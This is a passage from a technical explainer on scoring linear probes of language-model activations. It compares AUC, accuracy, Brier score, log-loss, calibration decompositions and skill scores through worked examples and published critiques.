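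A function that never decreases but is flat in places can change AUC, because it can turn different outputs into ties. Rounding the five outputs to 0 or 1 would lower AUC from 0.667 to 0.583. Computer arithmetic also creates ties when it rounds a very confident probe's highest probabilities to exactly 1. Researchers can avoid these ties by calculating AUC from the score w·h + b instead of the probability.

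### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

A probability has to change with the base rate, but a ranking does not. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then applies it to texts of which only 5% are positive. If each class still resembles its training examples, so that only the mix has changed, statisticians call this *label shift*.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an activation is positive equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common such activations are among positives as among negatives. At a base rate of 50%, the prior odds are 1, so an output of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, means the likelihood ratio is 4. At a base rate of 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the odds for the same activations become 4 to 19 and the probability falls to 4/23, or 0.174.

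Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 texts, 50 are positive and 950 are negative. If 40% of positives and 10% of negatives produce activations like this one, those activations come from 20 positives and 95 negatives, so the fraction that are positive is 20/115, or 0.174.

The correction is simplest in log-odds. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, then

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

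In the example this is 1.386 − 2.944 − 0 = −1.558, which corresponds to a probability of 0.174. For a logistic-regression probe, the correction only subtracts 2.944 from the constant b, so the weights and the direction don't change. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, takes the general formula from a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that statisticians had known a special case for logistic regression since at least 1979.

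Tasche also warns that the new base rate alone doesn't determine the correction, because the right formula depends on what else has changed. One alternative multiplies every output by the same factor so that the average matches the new base rate. If the factor is 2, an output of 0.8 becomes 1.6, which is not a probability. Capping such values at 1 creates ties among the highest outputs.

The log-odds correction is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change AUC, but it can change the other metrics a great deal. For activations with an uncorrected output of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.174, the correction lowers the expected log-loss from 1.37 to 0.46 and the expected Brier score from 0.54 to 0.14. It raises accuracy from 17% to 83%, because the corrected output falls below 0.5. A high AUC on a test set with a 5% base rate is therefore no evidence that the probe's probabilities suit that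 base rate.

### The formula for two normal classes

When the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, AUC has a simple formula. A linear probe's score is a sum of many terms, so this is sometimes a reasonable approximation. Measure the scores in units of their standard deviation, which we assume is the same for both classes, and let the negatives have a mean of 0 and the positives a mean of d. The score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative is then normal too, with a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

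AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The base rate appears nowhere in this formula. It does appear in the true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities at a score s is ds − d²/2, so the true log-odds are

ds − d²/2 + ln(π/(1 − π))

This is a logistic function of the score, with the base rate only in the constant, as in the correction above.

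The table shows AUC for several values of d, with two other measures of the same separation. One is the best accuracy any threshold can achieve when half the examples are positive, which is Φ(d/2). The other is the hit rate at the threshold where 1% of negatives cause false alarms.

| d | AUC | Best accuracy | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 69.1% | 9.2% |
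| 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.4% | 99.6% |

Even with an AUC of 0.92, a detector would miss more than 60% of positives if it had to keep its false alarm rate to 1%.

### Is AUC proper?

AUC is not a strictly proper score for probabilities, because doubling all the log-odds of a probe that outputs the true probabilities leaves its AUC unchanged. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) shows that AUC is not always proper even in the weaker sense, because ranking the examples by their true probabilities doesn't always give the highest expected AUC.

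His counterexample has four examples and three possible sets of labels:

| Labels of examples 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability | AUC of honest ranking | AUC of rival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | 31/48 ≈ 0.646 | 33/48 ≈ 0.688 |

Examples 1 and 2 are each positive with probability 1/2, example 3 with probability 7/16 and example 4 with probability 1/16. Ranking them by these probabilities ties examples 1 and 2 at the top, followed by 3 and then 4. The rival ranking moves example 3 to the top and has a higher AUC on average.

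This happens because AUC divides by the number of pairs, which depends on how many labels turn out positive. Moving example 3 to the top puts two more pairs in the right order if it is positive, and two more in the wrong order if examples 1 and 2 are. The second case is slightly more likely, so the move lowers the expected number of correctly ordered pairs. But two pairs are 2/3 of the total when there is one positive, which gives three pairs, and only 1/2 when there are two positives, which gives four. The expected gain in AUC is therefore 7/16 × 2/3 ≈ 0.29, which is larger than the expected loss of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Byrne shows that the honest ranking always has the highest expected Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, which is the raw number of correctly ordered pairs.

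He calls this example "rather contrived" and gives a more realistic one. A forecaster has to rank 100 outcomes, ten of which share a feature, and is unsure which of two models is right. Under model A, outcomes with the feature have a probability of 0.4 and the rest 0.5. Under model B, they have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9. With equal weight on each model, the averages are 0.675 and 0.7, so an honest forecaster ranks the outcomes with the feature lower. The expected AUC of this ranking is 0.496, worse than the 0.504 of the opposite ranking. Model B produces only about ten negatives, so each accounts for a large share of the positive-negative pairs, which gives extra weight to the ordering that is better under model B.

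Byrne also proves that honest ranking is optimal under any of these conditions:

- The number of positives is fixed in advance. He mentions a prediction contest that told its entrants that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive.
- The labels are independent of one another, given what the forecaster knows.
- The labels depend on some unknown factor, but for every value of that factor the honest ranking is optimal and is the same.

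Probe evaluations usually meet one of the first two conditions. A test set made of matched true and false statements has a fixed number of positives. If the researcher instead draws texts independently, one text's label gives no further information about another's once their activations are known. Byrne extends his results to this setting, in which the forecaster supplies a fixed rule that turns each example's features into a prediction, much as a trained probe does. The counterexamples involve strong dependence between labels, which could arise if a test set contained many texts about the same uncertain fact.

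AUC depends only on the order in which a probe ranks activations, even where ranking them by their true probabilities is optimal. A probe that correctly reports probabilities of 0.7 for some activations and 0.2 for others has the same AUC as one that reports 0.02 and 0.01 for them.

### Hand's objection

Hand argued that AUC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a way of comparing classifiers. As in the threshold losses behind the proper scoring rules, let a false alarm incur a loss of t and a miss a loss of 1 − t. For each t, a sensible user picks the threshold on the probe's scores that minimizes expected loss. If the user doesn't know t, a natural summary is the average of these minimum losses over some distribution of t. Hand showed that AUC is such a summary, but that its distribution of t depends on the classifier.

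The derivation is short for a calibrated probe, whose best threshold is t itself. Suppose we draw t at random from the probe's own outputs. Let f₁(t) and f₀(t) be the shares of positives and negatives with output t, and let π be the base rate. Because the probe is calibrated, the share of all examples that have output t and are positive is both t times the total share at t and πf₁(t). Similarly, 1 − t times the total share at t is (1 − π)f₀(t). The expected cost at t is

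t(1 − π)·P(negative scores at least t) + (1 − t)π·P(positive scores below t)

Averaging this over the probe's outputs replaces t with πf₁(t) and 1 − t with (1 − π)f₀(t). Both terms then compare a random positive with a random negative. The first gives π(1 − π) times the chance that the negative scores at least as high, and the second gives π(1 − π) times the chance that it scores strictly higher. The average cost is therefore

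2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

The weights differ, for example, between two calibrated probes at a base rate of 50%. Probe A outputs 0.2 for half of the activations and 0.8 for the other half, and its AUC is 0.80. Probe B outputs 0.4 for five-sixths of the activations and 1 for the rest, and its AUC is 0.667. For A, the average gives equal weight to a user who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm and one who considers it a quarter as bad. For B, the average gives five-sixths of the weight to a user who considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the rest to a user who doesn't mind misses.

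Hand considers this absurd because the seriousness of a mistake depends on the problem, not on which classifier made it. He likened it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. By contrast, log-loss and the Brier score use the same weights w(t) for every probe.

Hand proposed the *H measure*, which also averages the lowest cost but fixes the distribution of t in advance. His default distribution is proportional to t(1 − t), which gives moderate cost ratios more weight than extreme ones. He rescaled the result so that 0 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. Since the user still picks the best threshold for each t, strictly increasing changes to the scores don't affect the H measure either, but unlike AUC, it depends on the base rate. Hand accepted that his default weights were partly arbitrary but thought it more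 important that everyone used the same ones.

### The reply by Flach and colleagues

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Users may not know the best threshold, and one that was best on validation data may not be best on test data. They therefore separated the choice of threshold from the cost. In their version, t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen example. Neither rule mentions the classifier. Once they adjust the costs for the base rate, the expected loss is

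(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

This falls in a straight line as AUC rises, so ranking classifiers by AUC is the same as ranking them by expected loss.

Their result also links AUC to *balanced accuracy*, the average of the hit rate and the share of negatives correctly rejected. With the five examples at the start of this section, a threshold can go in six positions, from above all the scores to below all of them. Balanced accuracy at these positions is 50%, 66.7%, 41.7%, 58.3%, 75% and 50%, and the average is 56.9%. For a given number of examples, this average is a linear function of AUC.

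The reply removes the inconsistency by assuming a user whose costs are fixed but who ignores them and picks the threshold at random. Such a user has an expected loss of 1/4 even with a probe that ranks every example perfectly, because many of the random thresholds are bad. Hand's user sets the threshold sensibly but has costs that change with the probe.

AUC also makes sense for some more natural users. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the charge of incoherence to cases where the decision about an example depends only on its own score and the threshold. That excludes someone who has time to review only the top-scoring tenth of texts, because whether a text is reviewed depends on the other texts' scores. Hand gives a formula for this case. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be the share reviewed, and π is the proportion of positives,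 the average hit rate is π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC, which again increases linearly with AUC.

*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) extended this approach to other metrics. When costs are spread uniformly, using a fixed threshold leads to the error rate, setting the threshold to match the cost ratio leads to the Brier score, and setting it so that the share of examples selected matches the cost ratio leads to AUC. On this account, each metric reflects a different assumption about how someone will use the scores.

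Hand still objects to AUC. In 2022 he and Anagnostopoulos wrote that it "can lead to seriously misleading results", as quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, who agree that it is unsuitable as a measure of overall performance. But Flach and colleagues point out that the objection never applied to AUC as the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative, which means the same thing for every classifier. A researcher who asks only how well a direction orders the examples can rely on that meaning without settling the dispute about costs. The objection matters when someone infers from a probe's higher AUC that it would make fewer costly mistakes.

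### AUC near its ceiling

AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no one would accept. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. Suppose one probe catches every positive with no false alarms, while another catches only half of them at false-alarm rates up to 1% and all of them above that. The second probe misses half of the positives at the false-alarm rates a monitoring system might need, but its AUC is 0.995, against 1 for the first. When two ROC curves cross, the probe with the larger area may also be worse at the thresholds that matter, a weakness that Hand calls well known.

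For the same reason, AUC barely separates good probes from very good ones. In the table for normal classes, going from d = 4 to d = 5 raises AUC by only 0.002 but cuts the lowest possible error rate from 2.3% to 0.6%. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that its non-linear probes all had an AUC of at least 0.998 on a synthetic benchmark, but their accuracy ranged from 97.5% to 99.2%. The least accurate probe therefore made about three times as many errors as the most accurate.

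Differences this small are also sensitive to individual labels. In a test set with 100 positives and 100 negatives, each positive accounts for 1% of the pairs. If one text labelled positive is really negative, a probe's AUC can vary by up to 0.01, five times the difference between 0.998 and 1, depending on where the probe ranks that text.

AUC is 1 for any probe that scores every positive above every negative, no matter how small the gap. One probe might give every positive 0.51 and every negative 0.49, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both have an AUC of 1 and an accuracy of 100%, but the log-loss is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. This difference comes entirely from the scale of the scores, since multiplying the first probe's log-odds by about 115 gives the second's.

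## How can the metrics pick different winners on the same labels?

Suppose three probes for "this statement is true" read the same activations of ten held-out statements, five of them true and five false. Their outputs are:

| Probe | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 for all five | 0.90 for all five |
| Q | 0.99 for four, 0.001 for one | 0.01 for all five |
| R | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for one | 0.2 for four, 0.6 for one |

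The labels and base rate are the same for all three, yet each probe wins on at least one metric:

| Probe | AUC | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 50% | 0.405 | 1.156 |
| Q | 0.80 | 90% | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| R | 0.96 | 80% | 0.104 | 0.362 |

P has the best AUC, Q has the best accuracy and Brier score, and R has the best log-loss.

P scores every true statement above every false one, so its AUC is perfect. But all its outputs are above 0.5, so it calls every statement true and gets half of them wrong. The only problem is the scale of its outputs. If P is a logistic-regression probe, lowering its constant b by 3.4 changes the outputs to 0.77 for true statements and 0.23 for false ones. Its accuracy rises to 100%, its Brier score falls to 0.054 and its log-loss falls to 0.264, so P would win on all four metrics.

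Q's only mistake is a very confident one. It adds just 0.1 to Q's mean Brier score, so Q stays slightly ahead of R. But it accounts for 0.691 of Q's log-loss of 0.700, and a constant output of 0.5 would do slightly better, at 0.693. If Q had given the missed statement 0.03 instead of 0.001, its log-loss would have been 0.360, better than R's. Both outputs are a confident "false", but log-loss heavily weights thresholds near 0, where they differ.

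R makes two mistakes at the 0.5 threshold but misorders only one of the 25 pairs that AUC counts, because its true statement at 0.4 still outscores four of the five false ones. Q's missed true statement scores below all five false ones, so Q misorders five pairs and R has the higher AUC despite its lower accuracy.

### A reversal on real data

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, found a similar reversal among eleven systems that judge whether a generated text is faithful to its source. These systems aren't linear probes, but they raise the same problem because many of them output a raw score with no natural threshold. ANLI, a large language model, had the best average AUC over nine datasets, at 81.5%, and Q2, a system based on question answering, came third with 80.7%.

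To measure accuracy, Opitz fitted a logistic curve to each system's scores on eight of the datasets, applied a threshold of 0.5 on the ninth, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. Q2 now came first with 75.0% and ANLI second with 74.0%. ANLI's scores cluster more heavily at the two extremes, which Opitz suggests may make it harder to find a threshold that works on new data. The fitting method also affected the ranking. With calibration data from the same domain, a logistic curve put ANLI fifth with 66.9%, while searching for the best single threshold put it first with 77.7%, against 77.6% for Q2.

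A system can have high accuracy even when it ranks examples poorly. On one dataset, BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had the worst AUC of the eleven systems, at 49.3%, but the second-best accuracy, at 89.8%. Three other systems had the same accuracy, which suggests that all four gave every text the same label and that this label was correct for 89.8% of the texts.

### Splitting a score into three parts

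P's poor scores come from its scale, while Q's come partly from its ranking. A decomposition of the mean score separates the two:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Uncertainty* is the score of a constant output equal to the base rate. It depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every probe scored on the same labels. *Miscalibration* is how much the best recalibration of the probe's outputs would lower the score. *Discrimination* is how much lower the recalibrated outputs score than the constant. A good probe has low miscalibration and high discrimination.

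Everything depends on what counts as the best recalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues use *isotonic regression*, which may change the outputs in any way that never reverses their order. The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm finds the solution in a few steps:

1. Sort the examples by the probe's output, and put examples with the same output in one block.
2. Calculate the share of positives in each block.
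3. If a block has a higher share than the block above it, merge the two and calculate the share for the merged block.
4. Repeat until the shares never fall as the outputs rise. Each example's recalibrated output is the share in its block.

R has blocks at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their shares of true statements are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The share falls between 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm merges those two blocks into a block of two statements, one of them true. R's recalibrated outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1. Q has blocks at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.99, with shares of 1, 0 and 1. The algorithm merges the lower two into a block of six statements, one of them true, so Q's recalibrated outputs are 1/6 and 1. P's two blocks have shares of 0 and 1 and are already in order, so its outputs become 0 and 1.

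With five true and five false statements, the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the Brier score. The three probes then split as follows:

| Probe | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Q | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| R | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.200 | 0.050 |

Recalibration reverses the Brier ranking from Q, R, P to P, R, Q, matching the AUC ranking. Q had the best Brier score before recalibration because its outputs were better calibrated, although they separated the statements less well.

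Recalibrated log-loss gives the same order, with 0 for P, 0.139 for R and 0.270 for Q. However, which probe is better calibrated can depend on the score. Q has less miscalibration than R under the Brier score (0.017 against 0.054) but more under log-loss (0.429 against 0.223), because log-loss heavily penalises an output of 0.001 where the recalibrated value is 1/6.

Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. The algorithm picks the best order-preserving change to the outputs. Leaving the outputs alone and replacing them all with the base rate both preserve order, so the algorithm's result is at least as good as either. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, such as the three classes of an Othello square.

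### Why one recalibration serves every proper score

Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove, in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, that the same recalibrated outputs are best for both log-loss and the Brier score. The result also covers accuracy and other rules based on a fixed threshold. They credit a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues with the original proof for log-loss.

This is because, under any proper rule, the best single output for a block of examples is the block's share of positives, and moving the output further from that share never lowers the loss. When two neighbouring blocks are out of order, the lower block has the higher share of positives, but its output can't be higher than the upper block's. The best allowed choice is to give both blocks the same output, so they can be merged into one, and the best output for the merged block is again its share of positives.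 This argument holds for every proper rule. It depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, not their size, so the method also works for a probe that consists only of a direction.

*Calibeating* (2022) describes an older version of the split without the restriction on order, in which recalibration may change each distinct output to any value. In our example, P, Q and R would then all have the same perfect discrimination of 0.25. Each distinct output of R occurs only with true statements or only with false ones, so changing 0.4 to 1 and 0.6 to 0 would remove every error. A logistic-regression probe rarely gives two activations exactly the same output, so without the restriction almost any probe would appear to discriminate perfectly.

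Researchers often avoid this problem by grouping nearby outputs into bins, but the result depends on which bins they use. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the calibration plot for a set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, changes drastically between nine, ten and eleven bins. Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data.

Recalibration changes AUC because merging blocks creates ties. R's AUC rises from 0.96 to 0.98 and Q's from 0.80 to 0.90. Each ROC curve loses its dips and becomes the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the original.

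### The split on real forecasts

The solar-flare forecasts show a reversal like the one between Q and R. ASSA had a better Brier score than MCSTAT but discriminated less well. Dimitriadis and colleagues report miscalibration of 0.007 and discrimination of 0.035 for ASSA, compared with 0.034 and 0.052 for MCSTAT. Subtracting discrimination from the uncertainty of 0.211 gives recalibrated Brier scores of 0.176 for ASSA and 0.159 for MCSTAT, so MCSTAT is better after recalibration.

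The rain forecasts for Niamey are a more extreme case. The European weather centre's ensemble forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.234 of a simple forecast based on climate records. But the ensemble had higher discrimination than the climate forecast, 0.044 against 0.032, and after recalibration it would have had the better Brier score, 0.200 against 0.212. A researcher who relied only on the raw scores would have concluded that the ensemble had no useful information about rain.

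In another forecasting contest, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that AUC was only weakly associated with the Brier score across the entries but strongly associated with the discrimination term. They recommend the discrimination term as an alternative to AUC.

These figures slightly overstate how well the forecasts discriminate, because the recalibration is fitted to the same labels that are used for scoring. Suppose a probe gives random scores to one true and one false statement. Half the time it ranks them correctly, and recalibration gives it a discrimination of 0.25. Otherwise the algorithm pools the two statements and the discrimination is 0. The average is 0.125, even though the probe has no information. For balanced test sets without ties, the average falls to about 0.054 with ten statements and 0.0016 with a thousand. The gap of 0.033 between R and Q would therefore mean little on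 ten real statements. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) also warns that this algorithm's estimates of the two terms are systematically biased. Fitting the recalibration on separate data avoids rewarding a probe for chance patterns in the test labels.

### Two calibrated probes that still disagree

Recalibration made the proper scores agree about P, Q and R, but it doesn't always. Suppose two perfectly calibrated probes read activations from a set of statements, half of which are true. Probe C outputs 1 or 0 for 28% of the statements, is always right about those, and outputs 0.5 for the rest. It might have found a cue that reliably shows whether a statement is true but is often absent. Probe D outputs 0.75 for half of the statements and 0.25 for the other half, as if it relied on a weak cue that is always present.

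| Probe | AUC | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.741 | 64% | 0.1800 | 0.499 |
| D | 0.750 | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.562 |

D wins on AUC and accuracy, and C wins on the Brier score and log-loss. C's accuracy is 64% if it guesses on the 72%, because it is right about the other 28% and about half of the guesses. Its squared error is 0.25 on the 72% and zero elsewhere. In computing its AUC, a pair of one true and one false statement loses half a point when both score 0.5, and no other pair loses anything, so the AUC is 1 − 0.72²/2. D's squared error is 0.0625 when it favors the correct label, which happens 75% of the time, and 0.5625 otherwise.

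Both probes are perfectly calibrated and have the same 50% base rate, so the metrics disagree because each probe is more informative at different thresholds. C has the lower threshold loss at every threshold below 0.347 or above 0.653, and D has the lower loss in between. Accuracy uses only the threshold of 0.5, where D is well ahead. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and C's advantage near the ends slightly outweighs D's in the middle. Log-loss puts more weight on the ends, so C's lead is larger.

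The ROC curves also cross twice. With no false alarms, C catches 28% of the true statements and D catches none. C's curve is higher at false-alarm rates below 14% and above 58%, and D's is higher in between. D's lead in that middle range is just large enough to give it the higher AUC.

The metrics differ in how often C's predictions must be certain before C beats D. The table gives the required share of statements for each metric.

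| Metric | Share at which C overtakes D |
|---|---|
| Log-loss | 18.9% |
| Brier score | 25.0% |
| AUC | 29.3% |
| Accuracy | 50.0% |

If C were certain about 22% of the statements, it would win on log-loss and lose on the Brier score, even though both scores are strictly proper and both probes are calibrated. At 40%, it would win on every metric except accuracy. Between 18.9% and 50%, a researcher could therefore make either probe win by choosing the metric.

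### When no proper score can disagree

Some comparisons between calibrated probes don't depend on the choice of score. If two calibrated probes predict the same labels and one probe's ROC curve never falls below the other's, that probe scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove this and its converse, that if one probe does at least as well at every threshold, its ROC curve never falls below the other's.

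The proof of the first part takes only a few steps. With a base rate of π, a threshold of t leads to an expected loss of

(1 − π)·t·(false-alarm rate) + π·(1 − t)·(1 − hit rate)

At a given false-alarm rate, a higher hit rate means a lower loss, so for every point on the lower ROC curve, the upper curve has a point with a loss at least as low. A calibrated probe gets the lowest loss on its curve by using t as the threshold. The probe with the upper curve therefore has a loss no greater than its rival's at t. This is true for every t, and every proper rule is a weighted sum of threshold losses, so the probe with the upper curve also has a loss no greater than its rival's under every proper rule.

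The proof needs calibration because a miscalibrated probe doesn't operate at the best point on its ROC curve. P's curve is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 P labels everything true, which puts it at the top-right corner of the plot.

The same authors show that two probes' ROC curves cross exactly as often as their threshold-loss curves. For C and D, both pairs of curves cross twice. If neither ROC curve dominates, each probe is better at some thresholds, so each scores better under at least one proper scoring rule.

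The result can also be stated using only the probes' outputs. Calling every activation positive gives an average loss of t(1 − π). Switching to a negative call on an activation with a calibrated output of x reduces its expected loss by t(1 − x) − (1 − t)x = t − x, so switching helps whenever x is below t. Averaged over all activations, the reduction at t = 0.3 is 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.042 for C, which outputs 0 on 14% of statements, and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for D. A calibrated probe whose outputs lie closer to 0 and 1 achieves a larger reduction, and it dominates another calibrated probe if its reduction is at least as large at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues call such a probe *sharper*. C isn't sharper than D, because D's reduction is larger at thresholds in the middle.

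DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, reached the same ordering from a different starting point. They call one calibrated forecaster *at least as refined* as another if someone could reproduce the second's behaviour using only the first's forecasts and a randomising device. C would meet this condition relative to D if it were certain about half of the statements. To imitate D, someone would report 0.75 when C outputs 1 and 0.25 when it outputs 0, and toss a coin to choose between the two when it outputs 0.5. Half of the 0.75 reports would then come from statements that are all true and half from statements of which 50% are true, so 75% of the statements given 0.75 would be true, as with D. Since anyone who has C's outputs could imitate D, D can't be more useful for any decision. This is also why C overtakes D on accuracy, the last metric to change, at 50%.

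DeGroot and Fienberg stress that refinement is only a partial ordering. A forecaster who always states the base rate is at the bottom and one who is always certain and right is at the top, but many pairs in between can't be compared. Any strictly proper rule makes the ordering complete by giving each forecaster a number. Different rules order some of these pairs differently, including the original C and D.

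Once the three probes at the start of this section are recalibrated, no proper score can put Q above R or R above P, because their ROC curves are nested. P's curve reaches a hit rate of 100% with no false alarms. R's starts at a hit rate of 80% and reaches 100% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Q's also starts at 80% but reaches 100% only at a false-alarm rate of 100%. Accuracy comes closest to reversing this order, since Q and R tie at 90% if a coin toss decides R's outputs of exactly 0.5.

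A researcher can run the same check on real probes by recalibrating both and plotting their ROC curves together. If the curves are nested, the proper scores can rank the raw outputs differently only because of miscalibration, which may or may not matter for choosing a probe. If the curves cross, the proper scores may still rank the probes differently after recalibration.

### Sampling noise

All of these comparisons depend on which examples are in the test set, so rival probes should be tested on the same ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues restricted their solar-flare comparison to days on which every forecast was available for this reason. Sharing examples also makes the comparison more precise, because examples that are hard for both probes don't add noise to the difference. For probes with 90% and 91% accuracy, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.3 percentage points on separate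 test sets of 1,000 statements each. If they share a test set and exactly one of them is right on only 30 statements, it is about 0.55 points. For log-loss, the researcher can subtract one probe's loss from the other's on each example and measure how much the differences vary, or repeatedly resample the examples and recalculate the gap. A few examples may decide the result. Without its one missed statement, Q's log-loss would fall from 0.700 to 0.010, and Q would easily beat R. Resampling can't reveal a kind of confident mistake that never occurs in the test set, so a small spread in log-loss may be misleading. AUC is less sensitive to any single extreme output, but its precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. It is the average, over positives, of the share of negatives that each one outscores, so with 20 positives and 980 negatives it is about as noisy as an average of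 20 numbers.

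## How can probes for a common and a rare concept be compared?

When rival concepts apply to different texts, the uncertainty term in a proper score no longer cancels, and it can be much larger than any real difference between the probes. The table shows the scores of a constant guess, which is the base rate whatever the activation.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
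| 2% | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

Suppose half of a set of texts are in the past tense and 2% mention a court case. A past-tense probe with an accuracy of 95% and a Brier score of 0.04 has learned a lot. But giving every text the same 2% chance of mentioning a court case scores better on both metrics, with an accuracy of 98% and a Brier score of about 0.02. Of the four metrics, only AUC gives a constant guess the same score for both concepts, which is 0.5.

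The F1 score instead favours common concepts. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate. This is 0.04 at a base rate of 2%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%.

### Skill scores

One repair is to measure how far a probe improves on the constant guess. For a loss such as the Brier score, the *skill score* is

skill = 1 − (probe's loss) / (constant guess's loss)

The Brier skill score is 1 minus the probe's Brier score divided by π(1 − π), the Brier score of always guessing the concept's base rate π. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for this constant guess and negative for anything worse. The past-tense probe's Brier score of 0.04 becomes a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84, while the constant guess for court cases gets 0.

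*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports Brier skill, AUC and F1 for probes that predict from a model's activations whether its code is correct. The probes are ensembles of decision trees, not linear probes, but the metrics work the same way. On a benchmark of library-heavy programming tasks, a probe on GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of 0.637 and an F1 of 0.554, but its Brier skill was −0.028. It ranked programs better than chance, but its probabilities were slightly worse than a constant guess. On a second benchmark, the probe with the highest F1 (0.958) had an AUC of 0.891, while a probe on another model had a higher AUC (0.903) but an F1 of only 0.848. A difference between the two models' shares of correct programs could produce this reversal.

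*Winkler's score* is another way to put different base rates on one scale. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, use it to compare "assessors", classifiers that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The language models differ in accuracy, so the assessors face different base rates. If c is the base rate and q the output, each example scores

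- [(1 − c)² − (1 − q)²] / β if the label is 1
- (c² − q²) / β if the label is 0

where β is c² if q is at most c, and (1 − c)² otherwise. The average is again 0 for the constant guess and 1 for a perfect probe.

For a rare concept, Winkler's score heavily penalizes outputs below the base rate c on positive examples. With c = 0.02, a positive example that gets an output of 0.5 scores 0.74, but one that gets 0.001 scores −94. If a probe is otherwise perfect on 1,000 examples, that second output lowers its Winkler score to 0.905 and its Brier skill to 0.949. Winkler's score weights the loss at each threshold by 2/c² below c and by 2/(1 − c)² above it, so at a base rate of 2%, thresholds below 0.02 get 98% of the total weight. The score is still strictly proper for a fixed c, but it can rank two probes for the same concept differently from the Brier score. Brier skill always ranks them the same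 way as the Brier score, because it divides both probes' Brier scores by the same number.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their assessors did not get a Winkler's score above 0 for the least accurate language models. Their raw Brier scores could still have looked good, because a constant prediction does well when a model nearly always fails.

### Usable information

Dividing by the constant guess's loss is one option, and subtracting from it is another. For log-loss, the constant guess scores the entropy of the labels, H(Y), so the difference is

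usable information = H(Y) − log-loss

with both terms usually in bits, which means dividing a log-loss in natural units by 0.693. A concept with a base rate of 50% has a label entropy of 1 bit, and one with a base rate of 2% has 0.141 bits.

This difference is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between label and activation, which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label on average. If h is the activation, the mutual information is I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h), where H(Y | h) is the average entropy that remains once the activation is known. The probe's expected log-loss exceeds H(Y | h) by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so

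H(Y) − log-loss ≤ I(Y; h)

A probe that outputs the true probabilities reaches the bound, and a worse probe falls below it.

Mutual information is suitable for the claim that a concept explains the activations. A probe predicts the label from the activation, but for a concept to explain the activations, knowing the label should reduce uncertainty about the activation. Mutual information measures this reduction too, because it is symmetric: on average, knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

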